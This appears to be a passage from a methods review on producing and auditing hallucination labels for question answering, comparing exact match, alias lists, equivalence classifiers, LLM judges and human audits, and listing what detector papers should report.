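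Detectors without training also improved. For Mistral on TriviaQA, using only the answer tokens raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.66 to 0.74 and the AUROC of a score based on the lowest token value from 0.63 to 0.75. These methods can't learn which script found the tokens. But the second score could still benefit from a difference in length, because the minimum over a longer stretch of text tends to be lower.

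Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by using one extractor throughout. They told GPT-4o to pick out the short answer whether or not it was correct, and discarded the cases where it failed. In a manual check, 96.6% of the extracted answers were accurate. Their basic probe on the answer tokens reached 0.82 on TriviaQA for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, somewhat below Orgad and colleagues' figures. But Luo and colleagues also used base models and only 2,000 training answers per dataset, while Orgad and colleagues planned for 10,000, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the leak.

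A direct test would take little computation: run the language model on the answers labelled right as well, and count how often its choice differs from the string search. Retraining the probe on the positions the model chooses would then show how much of the 0.85 remains. Orgad and colleagues chose their mixed procedure to save computation, and report that the models could extract answers from 95% to 99% of their own outputs on 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

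### Training that allows for label errors

If a and b are known and the same for all answers, a researcher can build them into training. The detector outputs its estimate of w, and the training program converts this to w′ = a + (1 − a − b)w before comparing it with the label. The detector can then give an answer a 0% chance of being wrong, even though 35% of such answers have hallucination labels. This corrects the probabilities and lets a logistic probe fit the labels better, but it doesn't restore the information that the label errors destroyed.

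When the error rates depend on the kind of answer, the program needs separate values of a and b for each kind. An audit can supply them for a few broad groups, such as short and long answers, but any error pattern that the researcher didn't think of stays in the labels. The worked audit found 70 right answers among the 200 labelled hallucinated, which is enough for two or three groups but not for every combination of length, question type and wording.

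Published evidence on methods for handling noisy labels comes mostly from other tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of text classification by Zhu and colleagues, which found that BERT, an older language model, coped well with random label errors but poorly with errors from automatic labelling rules. The noise-handling methods didn't always help, and sometimes made the classifier worse. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that tested how errors from automatic labelling affect hallucination detectors.

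The final comparison needs labels that don't come from the grader, whichever training method a researcher uses. The 400 audited answers can provide these labels if the researcher keeps them, and any other answers to the same questions, out of the training data.

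## Repairing the labels or replacing the grader

If an audit finds too many wrong labels, the researcher can add reference answers, clean up each output before matching it, or have a trained classifier, a language model or people compare the answers instead. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) timed several graders on 10,000 answers in *PEDANTS*. Exact match took three seconds, their own small classifier took a minute, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. A person would take 28 to 167 hours at ten seconds to a minute per answer.

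| Option | What it fixes | What it still gets wrong | Cost for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aliases | Other names for the same thing | Full sentences, unlisted answers | One look-up per question, then seconds |
| Word boundaries | References found inside other words | Negations, several candidates | Seconds |
| Answer extraction | Full sentences, most negations | Other names, false details outside the extracted answer | One model call per answer |
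| Small equivalence classifier | Many rewordings | Anything that takes outside knowledge | About a minute |
| LLM judge | Most rewordings, many unlisted answers | Some invented details, some true additions | About $120 with GPT-4 in 2024 |
| People | Most errors that a web search can settle | Ambiguous questions | 28 to 167 hours |

### Adding aliases

Si and colleagues looked up reference answers in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and accepted every alias listed there. For example, "Sun Life Stadium" gained "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and three other names. For TriviaQA, they used the dataset's own alias list. They then regraded a system that copies short answers from retrieved passages. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

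| Dataset | Accepted answers per question | Exact match | Share of hallucination labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% → 54.7% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% → 36.4% | 2% |
| SQuAD, with retrieved passages | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% → 19.6% | 1% |

Si and colleagues checked 50 of the newly accepted answers per dataset and found that all 50 were right for TriviaQA, 48 for Natural Questions and 47 for SQuAD. Adding aliases is therefore safe under strict exact match, but it fixes little on Natural Questions. When people graded DPR, a similar retrieval system, on NQ-Open, its score rose by 13 points, so the 1.5-point gain from aliases is probably only about a tenth of what a full repair would achieve. Most of the remaining errors involve dates, lists and less specific locations, which no list of names covers.

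An alias can also be wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club. The answer is "the people's club", but the database adds "Everton F.C.", which doesn't answer the question. Another entry gives "France" as an alias of "Paris". Bad aliases seldom affect strict exact match, because the model would have to answer with exactly the bad alias. They affect inclusion match more. With "France" on the list, it accepts "Lyon, France" when the answer is Paris.

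### Cleaning up the output

Requiring word boundaries costs nothing, so there is little reason to leave it out of an inclusion match.

Answer extraction goes further by having a language model pick the short answer out of the output before the script applies strict exact match to it. The full Jordan sentence becomes "1995" and passes, while "In 1993, not 1995" becomes "1993" and fails. Current models do this well. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol cut 140 answers down to their core by deletion alone, and human auditors rejected only two.

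The extracted answer still has to match a string, so "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" fails as before. Extraction also removes false details elsewhere in the output before grading. It already takes a model call per answer, so asking the model for a verdict instead takes about as much compute. Extraction is mainly worthwhile when a probe needs the positions of the answer tokens.

### Classifiers that learn equivalence

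String comparison can be replaced more cheaply by training a small model to decide whether one answer can replace another. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines this relation in one direction only. A candidate can replace the reference if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. "July 4, 1960" can therefore replace "1960", but the reverse may not hold.

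BEM is a grader built by training BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 9,090 human ratings of SQuAD answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. On test answers that exact match had rejected, it agreed with the human raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for token F1 with a tuned cut-off. On 300 answers that a retrieval system gave to NQ-Open questions and that did not match the reference, it agreed with a manual check 87% of the time.

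BEM did far worse on ROPES, a reading test that supplies the passages. Li and colleagues labelled 1,688 ROPES answers for *CFMatch*, and BEM misjudged 702 of them. Exact match wrongly rejected 102, and token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 misjudged only 51. BEM tended to accept wrong words that were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "less" for "more" or "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Many HotpotQA questions also ask the model to choose between two similar things, so BEM could fail there in the same way.

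A more basic weakness of BEM for hallucination labels is that it may accept details a generative model has invented. Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepts answers more specific than the reference, such as those with a middle name or a fuller date. All its training answers came from real passages, so it had little chance to learn that an added detail can be fabricated.

PEDANTS, the successor to CFMatch, is smaller still, at 5 MB, and needs no graphics processor. It predicts the type of question and which of seven rules from trivia contests applies, then combines these predictions with word overlap, so it can treat answers with equal overlap differently. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but the rules accept the name and reject the incomplete date.

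Li and colleagues found GPT-4 the most robust grader across their datasets, followed by PEDANTS. When the vocabulary is unfamiliar, PEDANTS falls back on something close to word overlap, and it may not treat "chilly" as a synonym of "cold". It is a sensible choice for repeated grading during development, but its reliance on familiar words is a concern for final labels, because rare wording can also raise a detector's suspicion score.

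### What the judge is asked to decide

An LLM judge can recognise synonyms and knows that Pawtucket is in Rhode Island. But its labels depend heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination, as Valjakka and colleagues showed by comparing two definitions. Let R be the set of references and c any claim in the answer:

```
Reference faithfulness:  hallucinated if, for some c, R does not support c
Factual correctness:     hallucinated if, for some c, R contradicts c,
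                         or c is specific, checkable and false
```

Under faithfulness, the answer may contain nothing beyond the reference. Under factual correctness, it may contain nothing false. The definitions disagree when a right answer comes with a true addition. With "1995" as the reference for Jordan's return:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| In 1995 | accepted | accepted |
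| In 1994 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| In 1995, with the Lakers | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| In 1995, with the Chicago Bulls | hallucinated | accepted |

Faithfulness is a suitable standard for summaries, but a trivia reference of one or two words is not meant to be complete. Valjakka and colleagues argue that detector papers still usually apply something like faithfulness, because their rules only compare the answer with the reference.

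They tested both definitions on their 900 answers, from three models answering the same 300 questions. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, using web searches when the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed at a kappa of 0.81. Seven judges then graded the answers, once with each definition in the prompt. The table gives each judge's kappa with the main annotator. The value to the left of each arrow is for the faithfulness prompt, and the value to the right is for the factual one.

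| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
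| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-off | 0.403 | 0.483 | 0.412 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator less than ROUGE-L did. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt, but its grades hardly changed when the definition did, so it had apparently been accepting answers with true additions all along. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models applied the instruction so differently. A researcher could not have predicted the difference from the models' general ability.

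The factual prompt was also longer, with a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge. To separate the effects of the two changes, Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers with a short and a structured version of each definition.

| Definition | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Nearly all of the difference came from the definition. The short factual prompt gets most of the benefit from its instruction to the judge that "information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true".

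Another experiment tested whether true additions cause the false hallucination labels. It used the 138 answers that both annotators had accepted and that GPT-5.6 Sol had shortened correctly. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 73 of the originals and 32 of the shortened versions. Additions therefore explain more than half of the false labels, though something else must explain the remaining 32.

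The annotators' instructions and the factual prompt state the same rule, so some gain was to be expected. People who labelled for faithfulness might well have agreed better with the other prompt, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't test this. The size of the gap still matters to anyone who wants factual labels. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for independent label errors to the 300 Llama answers, 134 of which the annotator had labelled hallucinated.

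| Labels from | False hallucination labels | False correct labels | Highest AUROC for a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 110 | 1 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 20 | 13 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 17 | 18 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-off | 15 | 70 | 0.75 |

Even the better judges make more errors as answers get longer, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of a detector's scores. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of the answers that the length cap had cut off, which were 258 of the 900. Long answers are harder for people too, but the two annotators' kappa fell only from 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on truncated ones, while GPT-5-mini's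 fell from 0.80 to 0.53. Asking for short answers therefore helps a judge as well as a string rule.

### How judges go wrong

A judge can miss an invented detail because it lacks the information to recognize it as false. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini accepted 21 to 24 of each generator's hallucinated answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 117 of Mistral's 153, although it had earlier passed all six of Valjakka and colleagues' simple test cases, including a right answer with a false detail attached. A few handmade examples can show that a judge follows the instructions, but they are weak evidence of how it will grade real outputs.

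Judges can also be too strict when the prompt doesn't require faithfulness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions with documents supplied, a judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. By those figures, 28% of its "incorrect" labels were wrong. The wrongly rejected answers were often consistent with the reference but less specific.

A grader can be stricter in one condition of a study than in another. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives models the first token of an answer as a cue, to test whether they can recall the rest. Its judge agreed with an author's labels on 93% of 200 responses, but underestimated accuracy by 6.3 points without the cue and 9.3 points with it. The measured benefit of the cue was therefore 20.1 points instead of an estimated 23.1. The 23.1 estimate has a wide margin of error, from 11.8 to 29.9, so the distortion is uncertain.

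Some judges don't always grade by the reference they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced references with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade by the replacements. Half of the answers matched the replacement, so guessing would score 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random wrong answers of the same type. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 97.6% to 64.2% on NQ-Open. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the replacement. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but favored their own answers over the reference.

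Lee and colleagues describe the drop as substantial for every judge, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in their main results. On NQ-Open, a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. The problem may be smaller with current reasoning models. A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference, as with NQ-Open's error about K'iche. Overruling does harm when the reference is right and the judge is out of date or shares a misconception with the model it grades.

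Shared beliefs matter most when a detector uses the same model as the judge, as the few-shot judge's inflated score on TRIVIA+ showed. A judge from another model family reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may still share errors.

Judges are less reliable on categories between right and wrong. *A-TMA* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, had a person grade 100 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 80% of the answers when the choices were correct, partially correct and incorrect, and on 93% when partially correct counted as acceptable. Refusals are also hard to judge. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator disagreed on 16% of the responses checked about whether the model had declined to answer. A separate "not attempted" grade is still useful, but its accuracy needs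 to be checked separately.

Finally, the same judge can give different labels on another day. Li and colleagues warn that updates to commercial models change their verdicts. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the same factual prompt on the same Llama answers, and the number of errors fell from 36 to 28. It isn't clear whether the model had changed or the difference was random. Switching to a different judge also changes some labels. On 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), another test of agents' memory, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% and with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%. If 7% or 8% of labels change with the judge, two detectors that are 0.02 apart could easily switch ranks, although the paper takes this agreement as evidence that the choice of judge wouldn't affect its own rankings.

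### Combining matching, a judge and people

A researcher can use each grader where it is most reliable:

1. Compare the whole normalised output with every alias, and accept strict exact matches.
2. Send every other output to a judge from a different model family, with the question, the references and the factual definition. Ask it to choose between right, hallucinated and declined.
3. Have people check random samples of the exact matches, the answers the judge accepted and the answers it rejected, without seeing the labels.

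Accepting strict matches before running the judge prevents it from rejecting an answer that is identical to the reference. It also accepts outputs that repeat a wrong or outdated reference, so the human sample has to include some exact matches.

Answers that contain the reference along with other text should also go to the judge. "In 1993, not 1995" and "In 1995, with the Lakers" both contain the reference "1995", and accepting them automatically would hide errors that a hallucination detector should find.

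How many judge calls this saves depends on the format of the answers. If 40% of the outputs match exactly, the researcher needs 40% fewer calls. If a chat model answers in full sentences, almost every output goes to the judge.

A drawback of the scheme is that all the judge's mistakes fall on outputs that didn't match. These tend to be longer or more unusually worded, so a detector that responds to length or wording may still score better than it should. Comparing the detector's scores for rejected and accepted correct answers in the human sample can show whether this happens. Sending a few hundred exact matches to the judge as well is a cheap extra test. If the judge rejects one, either the judge is mistaken or the reference answer is wrong.

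### When string matching is enough

String matching works well when answers are short and come from a small range of possibilities. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared a normalised string match with a GPT-5-mini judge on 128,613 answers to closed questions about medical images. The two graders agreed on 97.9%. An annotator checked 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the judge on 91.3% of them, which implies that string matching was wrong on about 1.9% of all the answers and the judge on about 0.2%. The paper concludes that the judge was at least 99.8% accurate, but nobody checked the answers on which both graders agreed.

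Trivia can come close to meeting these conditions if the prompt forces a bare answer and the dataset has good alias lists. Even a 2% labeling error rate can be too high for a very accurate model, because false labels make up a large share of its few hallucination labels. Researchers therefore need to repeat the audit when they switch to a more accurate model.

Where the audited error is small, string matching has advantages. It is practically free, so a researcher can regrade every answer after each change to the prompt. It also gives the same labels every time, and anyone can read the script to find out why an answer failed. Publishing a judge's verdicts makes the labels of existing answers just as reproducible, but labeling a new model's answers the same way requires the same judge, which its provider may have changed or withdrawn. An open-weight judge avoids that problem, although the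 three small ones that Valjakka and colleagues tested agreed with people less well than the best commercial judges.

### What a paper should report

Valjakka and colleagues recommend that papers state whether their labels measure faithfulness or factual correctness, and that they check automatic labels against a small human-labelled set. For a reader to judge a detector's results, a paper should report the following:

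- The definition of a hallucination, including whether a false side detail counts, how many answers were refusals, and how the labels treat them.
- The prompt, the decoding settings and the length cap, with the share of answers that the cap cut off and whether the grader saw text after the end marker.
- The exact matching rule: the normalisation steps, whether the reference must equal the output or only occur in it, the use of aliases and word boundaries, and any cut-off, including whether a score equal to it passes.
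- For a judge, the model version, the date, the full prompt and settings, and how much the labels changed when the researchers ran it again.
- The share of answers labelled hallucinated, separately for each model and dataset.
- The audit: how the researchers drew the sample, what the annotators could see, how well they agreed, and the error rate for each label with its margin.
- The AUROC of answer length alone, and each detector's AUROC on the human-labelled sample and under at least one other grader.
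- The questions, outputs, labels and grading code, so that other researchers can grade the same answers again.
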